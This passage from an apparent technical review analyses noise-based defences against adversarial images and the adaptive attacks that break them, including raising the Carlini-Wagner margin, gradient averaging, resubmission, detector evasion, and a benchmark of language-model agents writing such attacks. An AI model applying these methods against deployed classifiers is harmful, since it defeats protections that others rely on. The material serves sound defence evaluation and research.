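On MNIST, distortion grows almost linearly with the margin $\kappa$. On CIFAR-10, each extra logit of margin adds more than three times as much distortion at the top of the range as at the bottom, so the linear assumption fails for very large margins. An attacker facing noise with $\sigma = 1$ needs a margin of only a few logits, and these should add the least distortion per logit. If the rates at the bottom of each range also hold below $\kappa = 10$, a $\kappa$ of 5 adds about 0.26 to the distortion on MNIST and about 0.11 on CIFAR-10.

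An attacker with the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 0.5 could use a $\kappa$ of about 20. At that margin, the defender would need noise with $\sigma$ of about 11 to restore the true label on even a tenth of runs. These conversions are approximate, because Sharma and Chen attacked different networks from those used for NAC, and the same distance produces a larger margin on a network with larger logits.

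Very high values of $\kappa$ can make the attack less successful. On MNIST, *An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) reports that success against a distilled network fell once $\kappa$ exceeded 50, except with the easiest targets, because such confident adversarial examples are hard to produce even on an undefended network. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) reports that the attack found fewer adversarial examples at large $\kappa$ when its number of iterations was fixed. These declines occurred at values of $\kappa$ well above those needed to overcome NAC's noise.

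*Transfer Attacks Revisited* also concludes that raising $\kappa$ is a poor way to fool commercial image services from an attacker's own network, although in *TREND* (2020) transfer between networks improved when $\kappa$ rose from 0 to 30. This disagreement matters little for logit noise, because the attacker has the defender's network. The adversarial examples don't have to transfer, so $\kappa$ sets the relevant margin directly.

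The choice of $\kappa$ can decide whether a defence looks strong. Sharma and Chen attacked feature squeezing, a detector that compares the network's output for an image with its outputs for simplified copies, such as ones with fewer colours. On MNIST, none of the untargeted Carlini-Wagner examples got past the detector at $\kappa = 10$, the value its designers had used, but 87% did at $\kappa = 40$. *Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) therefore recommends running the attack at several values and comparing defences on examples with similar distortion. For NAC, that would mean reporting a curve of accuracy against distortion instead of the single figure of 93.60%.

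### When the attacker has to average

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is the standard way to attack a model with random parts. Athalye and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for adversarial examples that must survive random changes to the image. Let $f(x, r)$ be the model's output when its random draw is $r$. The attacker makes $n$ draws, $r_1$ to $r_n$, and follows the average of their gradients, $g$:

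$$g = \frac{\nabla_x f(x, r_1) + \dots + \nabla_x f(x, r_n)}{n}$$

Logit noise leaves each logit's gradient unchanged, so averaging 50 draws gives the attacker the same gradient but takes 50 times as much computation. An attacker who knows the weights and works with differences between logits therefore does not need EOT against NAC.

Unlike noise added to the logits, noise that passes through the network can change the logits' gradients. Take a single unit with the output $2\max(0, x + r)$, where $x = 0.1$ and the noise $r$ is +0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability. The unit is active on half the draws, where its gradient is 2, and inactive on the rest, where its gradient is 0. The gradient of the average output is 1, which no single draw gives. An attacker can estimate it by averaging the gradients over many draws.

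Tramèr and colleagues measured the benefit of averaging gradients when attacking ME-Net, a defence that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. On CIFAR-10, a PGD attack that used one random deletion pattern per step reduced accuracy to 35%. When they averaged the gradient over 40 patterns at each step, accuracy fell to 15%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated random resizing and padding in the same way in 2018.

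Noise in the logits is not in itself an obstacle to optimisation, and it can even help an attacker's search. The Jitter attack, which Schwinn and colleagues published in 2021, adds noise to the network's output in its loss function so that the search explores more of the wrong classes.

### Submitting the same image again

An attacker who needs only one success can also wait for a favourable draw. NAC's accuracy on MNIST under the Carlini-Wagner attack was 93.60%, so a single query produced a wrong label 6.4% of the time. If every image had that chance on each try, 50 independent tries would succeed at least once with a probability of

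$$1 - 0.936^{50} \approx 0.96$$

However, 6.4% is an average over images. If about 12% of the images lay on the boundary and the rest were far short of it, repeated attempts would soon fool the classifier on the first group and almost never on the rest. Success after 50 tries would then be nearer 12% than 96%. Either case is consistent with the published figures, which is a reason to score each image separately over many draws.

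An attacker who deliberately chooses the margin avoids this uncertainty. In the example with a boundary at 1.5, a distance of 1.3 leaves the image at a margin of −2. With noise of $\sigma = 1$, the network gives the image the attacker's label on 7.9% of runs, so the attacker has a 98% chance of at least one success in 50 tries. Without noise, the network would label the image correctly every time, so the noise reduces the distortion a persistent attacker needs.

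*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* tests this effect on randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the image. The researchers classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and divided them into groups, treating each group's vote as one prediction. As the number of tries grew, the random classifier's accuracy dropped below that of a version with fixed noise, which gives the same answer on every try. This happened even with 100 copies per vote, the number the method's designers used.

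Tramèr and colleagues found the same weakness in a classifier that computes its scores from ten random samples per class. It mislabelled even unaltered images on 5% to 10% of runs. At a 5% error rate, submitting the same image 45 times gives a 90% chance of at least one error. Drawing more samples would fix this, but each prediction would take more computation.

Using the same noise for every query would stop resubmission from working against NAC, but an attacker with the weights could then recover that noise from a single query. A defender could instead compute each draw from the image and a secret key, so that the same image always gets the same noise. But the attacker would only have to change one pixel by one level to get a new draw, with almost no effect on the margin.

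### Attackers who move further from the original

Experiments on other noise defences support the idea that a larger change overcomes the noise. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* compared defences that add random noise to an image or compress it just before the network classifies it. Against attackers who ignored the defence, all worked about equally well. With the best setting, accuracy recovered from 0% to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet.

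Dziedzic and Krishnan investigated why this protection disappears by adding increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to an adversarial ImageNet photograph and classifying it 100 times at each noise level. With little noise the network gave the attacker's label, with more noise it returned to the true label, and with too much it gave unrelated ones. The noise levels that restore the true label form what they call the recovery window. When they made the adversarial change larger, the window narrowed and then disappeared, even though they judged the larger changes still imperceptible.

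Pixel noise can move an image back across the decision boundary, so that the true label becomes the most common one. Logit noise can't do this because it leaves the image unchanged. Once the attacker's class has the largest clean logit, it remains the most probable label at every noise level. With two classes, the defender can at best reduce the attacker's success on that image towards 50%. An attacker should therefore find logit noise easier to overcome than the defences in this comparison.

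Dziedzic and Krishnan also tested an attacker who knows only that the defence disturbs the image in some way. This attacker prepared adversarial examples against random Laplace noise, using a single adaptive step. On CIFAR-10, those examples reduced accuracy to between 3% and 25% for three compression methods and Gaussian noise, to 39% for uniform noise and to 47% for Laplace noise. Their text gives a maximum of about 23.8% for the random defences, which conflicts with their table. They report that the attacker can reduce accuracy to 0% with an unlimited number of steps.

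The fully adaptive attack counts an image as successful only if its most frequent label over many noisy runs is wrong. This guards against lucky noise draws, a safeguard that the attack on NAC may have lacked.

Cao and Gong's *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (2017) considered a simpler adaptation. Their defence labels an image by a majority vote over random points around it. For most Carlini-Wagner examples of one MNIST digit, the classifier gave the true label to a majority of 10,000 such points. An attacker who knows this can lengthen the finished change $\delta$ to $(1+\alpha)\delta$, which moves the surrounding points across the boundary as well. Tramèr and colleagues note that other researchers broke this type of defence in 2018.

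### Detectors that use noise sensitivity

If the labels of adversarial examples near the boundary change easily, a defender could use that instability to detect them. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann proposed such a detector in 2019. It records how far the predicted class leads another class, adds noise to the image many times and measures how much the lead falls on average. If the fall is large, it flags the image as adversarial.

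The table shows the idea with invented numbers.

| Image | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 8 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner, κ = 0 | 0.1 | −6 | 6.1 |
| PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| PGD with EOT | 40 | 30 | 10 |

The detector catches the Carlini-Wagner image because noise returns it to the true class. It catches the PGD image because PGD pushes the lead far above that of any ordinary image, and noise removes a large part of that lead. EOT makes the image more stable under noise but leaves the initial lead abnormally high, which is why the designers' own attack with PGD and EOT had little success.

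Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective. They picked an ordinary image $x_t$ from another class and searched for an altered image $x'$ whose logits matched it, by minimising

$$\|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, the attack with the new objective always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the images when it used one type of noise and 10% when it used ten, compared with the 71.4% its designers had claimed. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the objective over noise draws, detection fell to 0%. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had independently presented a very similar attack in 2019.

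This detector could not use logit noise, because independent zero-mean noise leaves the average lead unchanged for every image. A defender could instead run NAC 20 times and reject any image whose label varies. That would catch almost every image on the boundary, but at $\kappa = 5$ the attacker's label would appear in all 20 runs 99.6% of the time. The check would also reject clean images with small margins.

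Hu and colleagues anticipated that attackers would raise the attack's confidence parameter, $\kappa$. Their 2019 detector rejects an image if noise changes the class probabilities too much or if an attack needs too many steps to change its label. A Carlini-Wagner image at $\kappa = 0$ should fail the noise check, while one with a very high $\kappa$ should fail the step check because it lies too far from any decision boundary.

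To get past both checks, Tramèr and colleagues made a high-confidence adversarial example with 100 steps of PGD, then ran a binary search along the straight line between it and the original image. They ran both checks at each point, moving the image closer to the original if it was stable under noise but too far from the boundary, and farther away if it was too sensitive to noise. The attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the images. A moderate $\kappa$ may therefore work best against a combined defence.

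### What defenders can reply

Noise does make an attack harder, because the attacker must change the image more, and for some defences the larger change is visible. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) randomised the threshold of a filter that turns each grey pixel black or white. An attacker who prepared images against three thresholds at once succeeded on 46.5% of untargeted attempts, more often than before, but the mean L2 distortion rose from 2.80 to 3.63 and many of the images became unrecognisable.

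Logit noise probably forces a smaller increase in distortion. On MNIST, the estimated increase of 0.26 for $\kappa = 5$ is about a sixth of the distance the attack needed without noise, and the doubling argument limits how much a larger $\sigma$ can add. This increase could still matter to an attacker who must stay very close to the original, but it matters much less to one who can use the whole of an ordinary distortion budget.

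Training the network with the noise might also improve the defence. Dziedzic and Krishnan found that perturbation defences offered almost no protection against adaptive attacks unless the network had been trained with the same perturbations. With logit noise, however, training could reduce the loss just by enlarging all of the logits. The noise would then be relatively small and would rarely change a label, as with a distilled network.

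NAC also needs little enough computation to be used alongside other defences, as Nguyen and colleagues proposed. But a combination needs its own adaptive test, because Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. ME-Net's adversarially trained version had an accuracy of 32% under their attack, while adversarial training alone gave the same type of network more than 40%. They think this was probably because the attack used in training was too weak against the random deletions. The same thing could happen if a defender generated training examples by attacking noisy logits at $\kappa = 0$, since many of those examples might not reach the boundary.

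### Attacks written by AI agents

The attack on NAC takes some expertise to devise but little to run. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that people would always have to design adaptive attacks by hand. They noted that AutoAttack had only partly succeeded against two defences that their own attacks had broken completely.

Language models have since made it possible to automate attacks in a different way, by having a model read a description of a defence and write an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they do this. An agent, a language model that can run code and revise its work, receives a defence's paper and code and must produce images that fool the defence. The researchers narrowed 612,495 papers down to 46 whose defences they could get to run, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a teaching course, rewritten to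 be easy to analyse.

An agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of those with original research code. A stronger model broke 54% of the course defences and 21% of those with research code. For defences with a published attack, giving the agents the attack paper did not significantly improve their results.

Carlini and colleagues warn that breaking a defence in the benchmark does not prove that its best form is broken, because some implementations are simplified or poorly tuned. The scores also date from March 2025, so they are a poor guide to what agents can do in late 2026.

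NAC is closer to the course exercises than to most research code. An agent would have to find the line that adds the noise, remove it during the search, raise $\kappa$ and restore the noise for the final test.

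## Noise at the input and inside the network

NAC adds its noise after the network has computed the logits, so an attacker who has the weights can ignore the noise when searching for adversarial images and still find them. Noise added to the pixels passes through every layer, so the output depends on how the network labels images near the one submitted. An attacker who ignores pixel noise is therefore attacking a different classifier from the one the defender runs.

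### What changes when the noise comes first

Let $m(x)$ be the logit margin. Logit noise adds a random number to $m(x)$, whereas input noise changes the margin to $m(x+\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ contains an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each pixel.

On a linear network, the two kinds of noise are equivalent. If the margin rises by $g$ per unit of distance in its steepest direction, only the part of $\varepsilon$ along that direction changes the margin, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $g\sigma$. The most probable label is then the one the network would give without noise, as with NAC.

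Input noise and logit noise have different effects when decision boundaries bend, as real ones do. Suppose the network labels everything around an image a 3, except for a flat strip 0.1 wide that it labels an 8, and an attack has moved the image to the middle of the strip. Under logit noise of any size, 8 remains the most probable label. Input noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ leaves the image inside the strip on only 16% of draws, so a majority vote returns a 3. Input noise therefore corrects this mistake, but it would cause one if the strip belonged to the true class.

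Input noise and logit noise also have different units. If training multiplies all the logits by 100, logit noise with $\sigma = 1$ becomes negligible, but the network still assigns the same labels to images with input noise.

### Fifty networks and a noisy input

Yuting Liang and Reza Samavi call the method in *Towards Robust Deep Learning with Ensemble Networks and Noisy Layers* "Noisy Logit", although it adds noise to the input. They reject adding noise to the logits because an adversary could average it away. Input noise makes every layer's output noisy, so querying an earlier layer does not reveal a clean value.

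In this case, averaging gives the mean of the logits over the neighbourhood of $x$ rather than $Z(x)$. That mean describes the noisy classifier better than $Z(x)$ does, so an attacker using EOT would want it anyway.

Input noise lowers accuracy, so Liang and Samavi compensate by having 50 networks vote. The networks share an architecture, but each uses a different distillation temperature, from 10 to 500. For MNIST, they trained each network on its own 1,100 images, and the networks averaged 94.0% accuracy. For CIFAR-10, they trained all the networks on the same 45,000 images, and the average was 72.4%. The noise has $\sigma = 0.5$ on MNIST and $\sigma = 0.03$ on CIFAR-10.

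The ensemble can optionally abstain when the two leading classes have similar numbers of votes, as judged by a binomial test at the 5% level. If the test is two-sided and all 50 votes go to two classes, the winner needs at least 33.

For the first test, Liang and Samavi ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on each network separately, for 15 images and all nine wrong labels, which gave 6,750 adversarial examples. For the other tests, they took the examples with the smallest changes from two or three different networks and added those changes together. The table shows how often the ensemble's vote was correct.

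| Examples made for | MNIST, no noise | MNIST, noise | CIFAR-10, no noise | CIFAR-10, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 90.5% | 86.0% | 89.3% | 88.0% |
| Two networks, superimposed | 66.3% | 94.1% | 85.9% | 87.0% |
| Three networks, superimposed | 22.2% | 72.2% | 88.9% | 88.3% |

The noise made the vote less accurate on both datasets when the adversarial examples were made for one network. Most of the other 49 networks already gave the right label, so noise could do little to improve the vote. On CIFAR-10, the noise made little difference in any test. The percentages in the last row correspond to 160 and 159 correct answers out of 180.

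The large improvements on MNIST need a closer look because the two columns use different adversarial examples. For the noisy ensemble, Liang and Samavi made new examples against noisy networks. They report the average size of the changes for each outcome as a percentage of the original image's L2 norm. Weighting these averages by how often each outcome occurred gives the overall averages.

| Examples made for (MNIST) | Mean change, no noise | Mean change, noise |
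|---|---|---|
| One network | 16.4% | 15.6% |
| Two networks, superimposed | 18.1% | 10.4% |
| Three networks, superimposed | 26.6% | 15.8% |

The superimposed changes used against the noisy ensemble were about 40% smaller than those used against the ordinary one. This could be because lucky noise draws make some attacks stop short of the boundary, and choosing the smallest changes from 50 networks selects these failures. In the first test, which involved no such choice, the sizes were similar and noise lowered accuracy. Much of the rise from 22.2% to 72.2% may therefore come from a weaker attack. Running the same images through both ensembles would have separated the two effects.

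With the abstention check, accuracy against three superimposed examples rose further, to 83.5% on MNIST and 98.5% on CIFAR-10. Abstaining cannot correct a wrong answer, so these figures must exclude the images on which the ensemble abstained.

None of the attacks targeted the whole noisy ensemble. An attacker who knew the defence would add up the logit differences of all 50 networks, average them over many noise draws, and keep changing the image until most of the networks gave the wrong label by a safe margin. The attacker should first divide each network's logits by its temperature, or the networks distilled at the highest temperatures would dominate the sum. Each step would take at least 50 times as much computation as a step against one network, but this is feasible for images this small.

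The noise itself would make the attack only slightly harder on CIFAR-10. If the boundary is flat, an image moved 0.06 past it (two standard deviations of the noise) gets the attacker's label on 98% of draws.

*Advanced defensive distillation with ensemble voting and noisy logits* (Liang and Samavi, 2023) is a journal article that extends the earlier work. Its method builds on defensive distillation and, unlike adversarial training, does not need adversarial examples for training.

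### Making the networks differ

An adversarial example made for one network often fools another with a similar structure. Yazdani, Karimi and Samavi (2023), in *DENL*, therefore replaced the 50 similar networks with ten that differ in their layers and filters. After training each network separately, they train all ten together with the loss

$$L = -R_{TL} + \lambda R_{LL}$$

where $R_{TL}$ is the average correlation between the networks' outputs and the true labels, and $R_{LL}$ is the average correlation between the outputs of each pair of networks. Minimising $L$ rewards networks that are accurate but make different mistakes. The constant $\lambda$ sets the balance, and 0.4 worked best. The input noise is the same as in Liang and Samavi's ensemble.

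The table gives accuracy after both stages of training.

| Ensemble | CIFAR-10, one network attacked | CIFAR-10, two | MNIST, one | MNIST, two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same architecture | 96.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 32.6% |
| Same architecture, noise | 97.2% | 96.1% | 82.6% | 83.9% |
| Varied architectures | 96.8% | 96.9% | 91.5% | 34.1% |
| Varied architectures, noise | 98.3% | 97.5% | 83.0% | 86.7% |

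The CIFAR-10 figures exceed the full ensemble's clean accuracy of 81.0% because Yazdani and colleagues attacked only images that the ensemble had labelled correctly. Varying the architectures raised accuracy by at most four percentage points. On MNIST, noise again hurt when the examples targeted one network and seemed to help a great deal when they targeted two. The superimposed changes were again smaller with noise. For the varied ensemble, they averaged 21.5% of the image's norm without noise and 12.5% with it, when the sizes in Yazdani, Karimi and Samavi's *Supplementary Materials for DENL* (2023) are weighted by outcome.

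These tests are not adaptive either. Each attack uses the gradients of only one or two of the ten networks, sets $\kappa$ to 0 and relies on the resulting examples to fool the rest. Examples at $\kappa = 0$ transfer poorly even between ordinary networks, so the high accuracies are weak evidence that the defence would withstand an attack on the whole ensemble.

Noise has a much smaller effect on transferred attacks when a single network has been adversarially trained. In *Noisy Computations during Inference* (2018), noise raised such a network's accuracy from 66.52% to 67.65% on CIFAR-10 adversarial examples made for another network. The paper makes no similar claim about white-box attackers, and notes that noisy gradients give a false sense of security against them.

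### A radius that holds against every attack

Input noise has the advantage that some of its protection can be proved to hold against any attack. If the defender takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of an image, as in randomised smoothing, a theorem gives a distance within which no change to the image can alter the result. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published the theorem in 2019, and both ensembles above use it.

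Let $p$ be the probability that a noisy copy of the image gets the label A. The attacker moves the image by $\delta$, which has length $d$. This moves the whole cloud of noisy copies and so changes how often each point in the space of images occurs. For a point that lies at $z$ from the original image, the new density divided by the old one is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\delta \cdot z}{\sigma^2} - \frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

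This ratio depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of the attack. The defender does not know the shape of the region that the classifier labels A, so the proof assumes the worst one. That region contains the points whose density falls the most, which are all the points behind a plane perpendicular to $\delta$.

For this region to have probability $p$, the plane must lie $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ ahead of the original image, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the Gaussian function $\Phi$. After the move the plane is closer by $d$, so A keeps a probability of at least

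$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

This stays above one half, and A keeps its majority, as long as $d$ is smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. A region of any other shape is harder to attack, so the result holds for every network and every attack, including adaptive ones.

The defender cannot compute $p$ exactly and has to estimate it from samples. Liang and Samavi use 10,000 noisy copies and a lower confidence bound with a 5% error level. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the bound is only $0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.9997$, and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9997) \approx 3.43$. The radius therefore cannot exceed about 0.10 on CIFAR-10, where $\sigma = 0.03$, or 1.72 on MNIST, where $\sigma = 0.5$.

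The CIFAR-10 limit is a fifth of the usual L2 budget of 0.5. It is also below 0.15, the mean distance that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed on an undefended network in Rony and colleagues' tests. A hundred times as many samples would raise the limit only to 0.14. To certify a distance of 0.5 with 10,000 samples, the defender would need a $\sigma$ of at least 0.15, five times the noise used here, and the networks would still have to label such noisy images almost perfectly.

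The guarantee also applies only to the most common label over many draws. In ordinary use, the ensemble may answer after a single noisy vote, and near the edge of the radius that answer can be wrong almost half the time.

### Why logit noise gives no radius of its own

The same theorem applies to NAC if its input is taken to be the list of logits instead of the image. Suppose the true class leads the attacker's class by $m$ logits, so that the logit margin is $-m$, and that no third class matters. The noisy classifier gives the true label with probability $p = \Phi(m/\sigma\sqrt{2})$. Putting this into the formula for the radius gives

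$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p) = \sigma \cdot \frac{m}{\sigma\sqrt{2}} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The noise level cancels out, so a lead of 3 logits gives a radius of 2.12 whether $\sigma$ is 0.1 or 10. The radius is the distance in logit space from the image's logits to the nearest point where the two classes tie. A defender can calculate it from the difference between the two clean logits.

Sampling weakens the certificate. With $\sigma = 1$, 10,000 draws can certify a radius of at most 3.43 in logit space, even when the top class leads by 20 logits and the nearest tie is 14.1 away.

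To convert either number into a distance between images, the defender needs a limit $K$ on how far the logits can move per unit of change in the image. The guaranteed distance is then $m/(K\sqrt{2})$, and this guarantee also holds without noise. With input noise, the defender does not need $K$ because they measure the network's behaviour at many images around the original.

### Noise trained into the layers

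NAC adds noise to an already trained network. Later defences trained the network with noise in its layers, which could in principle make the network itself harder to fool.

*Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) adds a layer of Gaussian noise before every convolution, with $\sigma = 0.2$ at the input and 0.1 before later convolutions. The noise stays on during training and use, and the classifier averages its probabilities over several runs. Ten runs are enough for clean images, though the main experiments used 50. Training with the noise is essential, because adding it only afterwards reduced accuracy to about 20% even without an attack.

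They explain the benefit with an approximation for small noise. Averaging the loss $\ell$ over the noise $\epsilon$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\ell_\epsilon] \approx \ell_0 + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2_\epsilon \ell_0\big)$$

where the last term measures how sharply the loss curves as the noise changes. Training with noise thus penalises curvature. Liu and colleagues also conclude that it limits how fast the loss can change, but for this they assume that the loss is convex, which is not true of deep networks in general.

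They adapted the Carlini-Wagner attack to the noise and ran it on CIFAR-10 at several fixed values of the constant $c$.

| Value of $c$ | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Self-Ensemble | 90.0% | 86.1% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 34.8% |
| No defence | 30.4% | 8.9% | 5.1% | 3.6% | 2.2% |

With a small fixed $c$, the attack fails on many images, whereas the original attack would raise $c$ until it succeeded. The table therefore shows that the attacker needs larger changes, but not that the defence would stay accurate against them. At an average distortion of 0.21, the attack succeeded on over 99% of images without the defence and on about 20% with it. Above an average distortion of 0.93, averaging 50 runs gave lower accuracy than a single run. This is expected once most draws give the attacker's label, because averaging then cancels out the occasional draw that gives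 the true label.

He, Rakin and Fan (2019), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, argued that earlier noise layers worked mainly by making the attacker's gradients random. In their method, each layer's weights or outputs $v$ become $v + \alpha\eta$, where $\eta$ is noise with the same standard deviation as the values in $v$, and $\alpha$ is learned during training. With ordinary training, $\alpha$ fell below 0.01 in every layer because noise raises the loss. It stayed substantial only with adversarial training against the noisy network, where $\alpha$ ranged from 0.05 to 0.77 in the first five layers.

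The resulting ResNet-20, a small network, correctly labelled 84.9% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 45.9% of images attacked with PGD. He et al. also ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, but with $\kappa = 0$ and only ten gradient steps for each value of $c$, compared with 10,000 in the original paper.

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2020), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, placed the noise just before the last layer, in a network they call WCA-Net. If $f(x)$ is the input to that layer, $W$ and $b$ are its weights and offsets, and $z$ is the noise, then

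$$\tilde Z(x) = W\big(f(x) + z\big) + b = Z(x) + Wz$$

The last layer is linear, so this is logit noise. Unlike NAC's noise, it is correlated across classes, and training controls its size. But it does not depend on the image and leaves every logit's gradient unchanged.

Training rewards noise that points in the directions the last layer uses, and limits the size of the weights so that the network cannot simply enlarge its logits. The justification is a bound for two classes. If the true class leads by $m$ and the noise in that lead has standard deviation $s$, the error rate is $\Phi(-m/s)$. The slope of $\Phi$ is never more than $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so an attack that lowers the lead by $\Delta$ can raise the error rate by at most

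$$\frac{\Delta}{s\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

More noise shrinks this bound, but the bound limits only the difference between clean and attacked accuracy. With $\Delta = 10$ and $s = 20$, the attack adds at most 20 percentage points of error, but a clean image whose correct logit leads by 10 is already misclassified 31% of the time.

WCA-Net's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.2%, so on most images the true class must lead by several times $s$. Its accuracy under PGD was 71.4% when the attacker averaged gradients over 50 draws, compared with 3.9% for the undefended network. In the version most like NAC, which trained the network first and then learned only the noise, accuracy under PGD was 41.6%. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, the full version's accuracy fell from 89.4% at $\kappa = 0.1$ to 55.0% at $\kappa = 5$, and Parametric Noise Injection's fell from 66.1% at $\kappa = 0.1$ to 16.0% at $\kappa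 = 2$.

Some of Eustratiadis and colleagues' results suggest that PGD was not finding the worst changes. A stronger version with 100 random restarts reduced accuracy to 73.2% at a budget of 1/255 and only to 69.7% at 16/255, although a larger budget gives the attacker many more options. The Square attack, which only queries the model, reduced accuracy to 49.0% at 8/255, while the white-box attack left it at 71.2%. The researchers' checklist includes a query-only attack beating a white-box one as a warning sign, but they checked for this with a different attack, which changes only a few pixels. Some of Square's success may be due to lucky draws, since it submits many images and its results also barely changed with the budget.

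Two years later, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues attacked their own defence and several similar ones in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022). Their attack extends EOT by also averaging the gradient over 16 slightly different copies of the image, so that small irregularities in the loss do not misdirect the search. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Learn2Perturb extends Parametric Noise Injection, and SE-SNN adds learned noise before the last layer, as WCA-Net does.

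| Defence | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 100 steps | 100 steps with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parametric Noise Injection | 49.4% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1% | 20.5% | 18.2% |
| SE-SNN | 39.8% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| WCA-Net | 61.7% | 58.6% | 37.6% |

Running PGD for longer was enough to remove most of the apparent robustness of two of the four defences. WCA-Net kept the most robustness, but on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the attack reduced its accuracy from 39.0% to 10.8%. Eustratiadis and colleagues retrained the defences for these tests, so the figures differ somewhat from the original ones.

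In tests with ten steps, averaging over 16 draws reduced WCA-Net's accuracy from 72.0% to 58.4%, averaging over 16 nearby images reduced it to 61.1%, and doing both reduced it to 53.3%. Doing both requires 256 gradients per step instead of 16, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

Even 37.6% may be too high for WCA-Net. Its noise only adds $Wz$ to the logits, so the attack on NAC that leaves out the noise and raises $\kappa$ should work against it too. The same applies to SE-SNN. Leaving out the noise is less exact against Random Self-Ensemble and Parametric Noise Injection, because their noise passes through later layers and changes the gradients.

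The 2022 tests did not include Random Self-Ensemble. The WCA-Net paper lists Random Self-Ensemble's accuracy under PGD as 40.0%, but some of the figures in that table come from earlier papers, so the attack may not have been adaptive.

### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

A more elaborate defence uses input noise to try to remove the attacker's change before classification. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the submitted image, which should drown out a small adversarial change. The defender then removes the noise with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to turn noise into a picture in many small steps, and classifies the result. The added noise is random, and the denoising steps can also draw fresh random numbers.

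*Purify++* (2023) varied the amount of randomness in the cleaning steps from none to the usual level. Accuracy under attack peaked at 93.36% with three quarters of the usual amount. Later estimates of the robustness of diffusion-based cleaning are far lower, so this result is better evidence that the amount of randomness matters than of how much protection it gives.

The defence is hard to test because an attacker needs gradients through the whole chain of cleaning steps. These take a lot of computation and change from run to run. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how estimates of accuracy under attack fell as the tests improved. One re-examination found 45.83%. A further test controlled the randomness so that the attacker faced a deterministic system, and accuracy dropped to 16.8%.

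*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) uses the same kind of test to find out which random numbers matter. The attacker knows the network's weights and the exact draws the defender will use. The paper compares a cleaning process that draws new random numbers at each step with one that draws none after the initial noise. Revealing the initial noise makes the second process fully predictable but leaves the first partly random. The paper concludes from these attacks on CIFAR-10 that randomness in both the added noise and the cleaning steps is critical to robustness. Earlier explanations had focused on the added noise.

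If the two estimates are comparable, about 29 of the 46 percentage points depend on the attacker not knowing the draws. This split is rough because the estimates may come from different set-ups. The 16.8% is also not a forecast of what a real attacker would achieve, because the defender draws fresh numbers without revealing them in advance, and a change tailored to one set of draws may fail on the next.

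This unpredictability can provide real protection, unlike NAC's. Different draws can send the same image along different routes through the cleaning steps, so the most effective change to the image may point in a different direction each time. According to Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' analysis, this is the kind of situation in which randomness can help.

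## Output noise against attackers who can only query

Output noise is a more sensible defence against an attacker who can only submit images than against a white-box attacker, because the query-only attacker has no clean logits and must use noisy outputs to work out how to change the image.

### Finding a direction from noisy scores

Without the weights, an attacker can estimate a gradient by comparing the scores of nearly identical images. Let $f(x)$ be the true class's lead over its strongest rival. The attacker moves the image by a small step $\mu$ in each of $m$ random directions $u_i$ and computes

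$$\hat g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{f(x+\mu u_i) - f(x)}{\mu}\, u_i$$

Random search is simpler. The attacker makes a random change, keeps it if $f$ falls and discards it otherwise. The Square attack does this with square patches of pixels. Both methods depend on a small difference between the answers to two queries.

Suppose a step changes the score by 0.01 and each answer contains fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two answers then has noise of 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.14, fourteen times the signal. Averaging $N$ pairs of queries divides this noise by $\sqrt N$. To bring it down to the size of the signal $\Delta$, the attacker needs

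$$N = \frac{2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

or 200 pairs. The attacker would then judge correctly whether the step helps about 84% of the time. Raising this to 98% takes 800 pairs.

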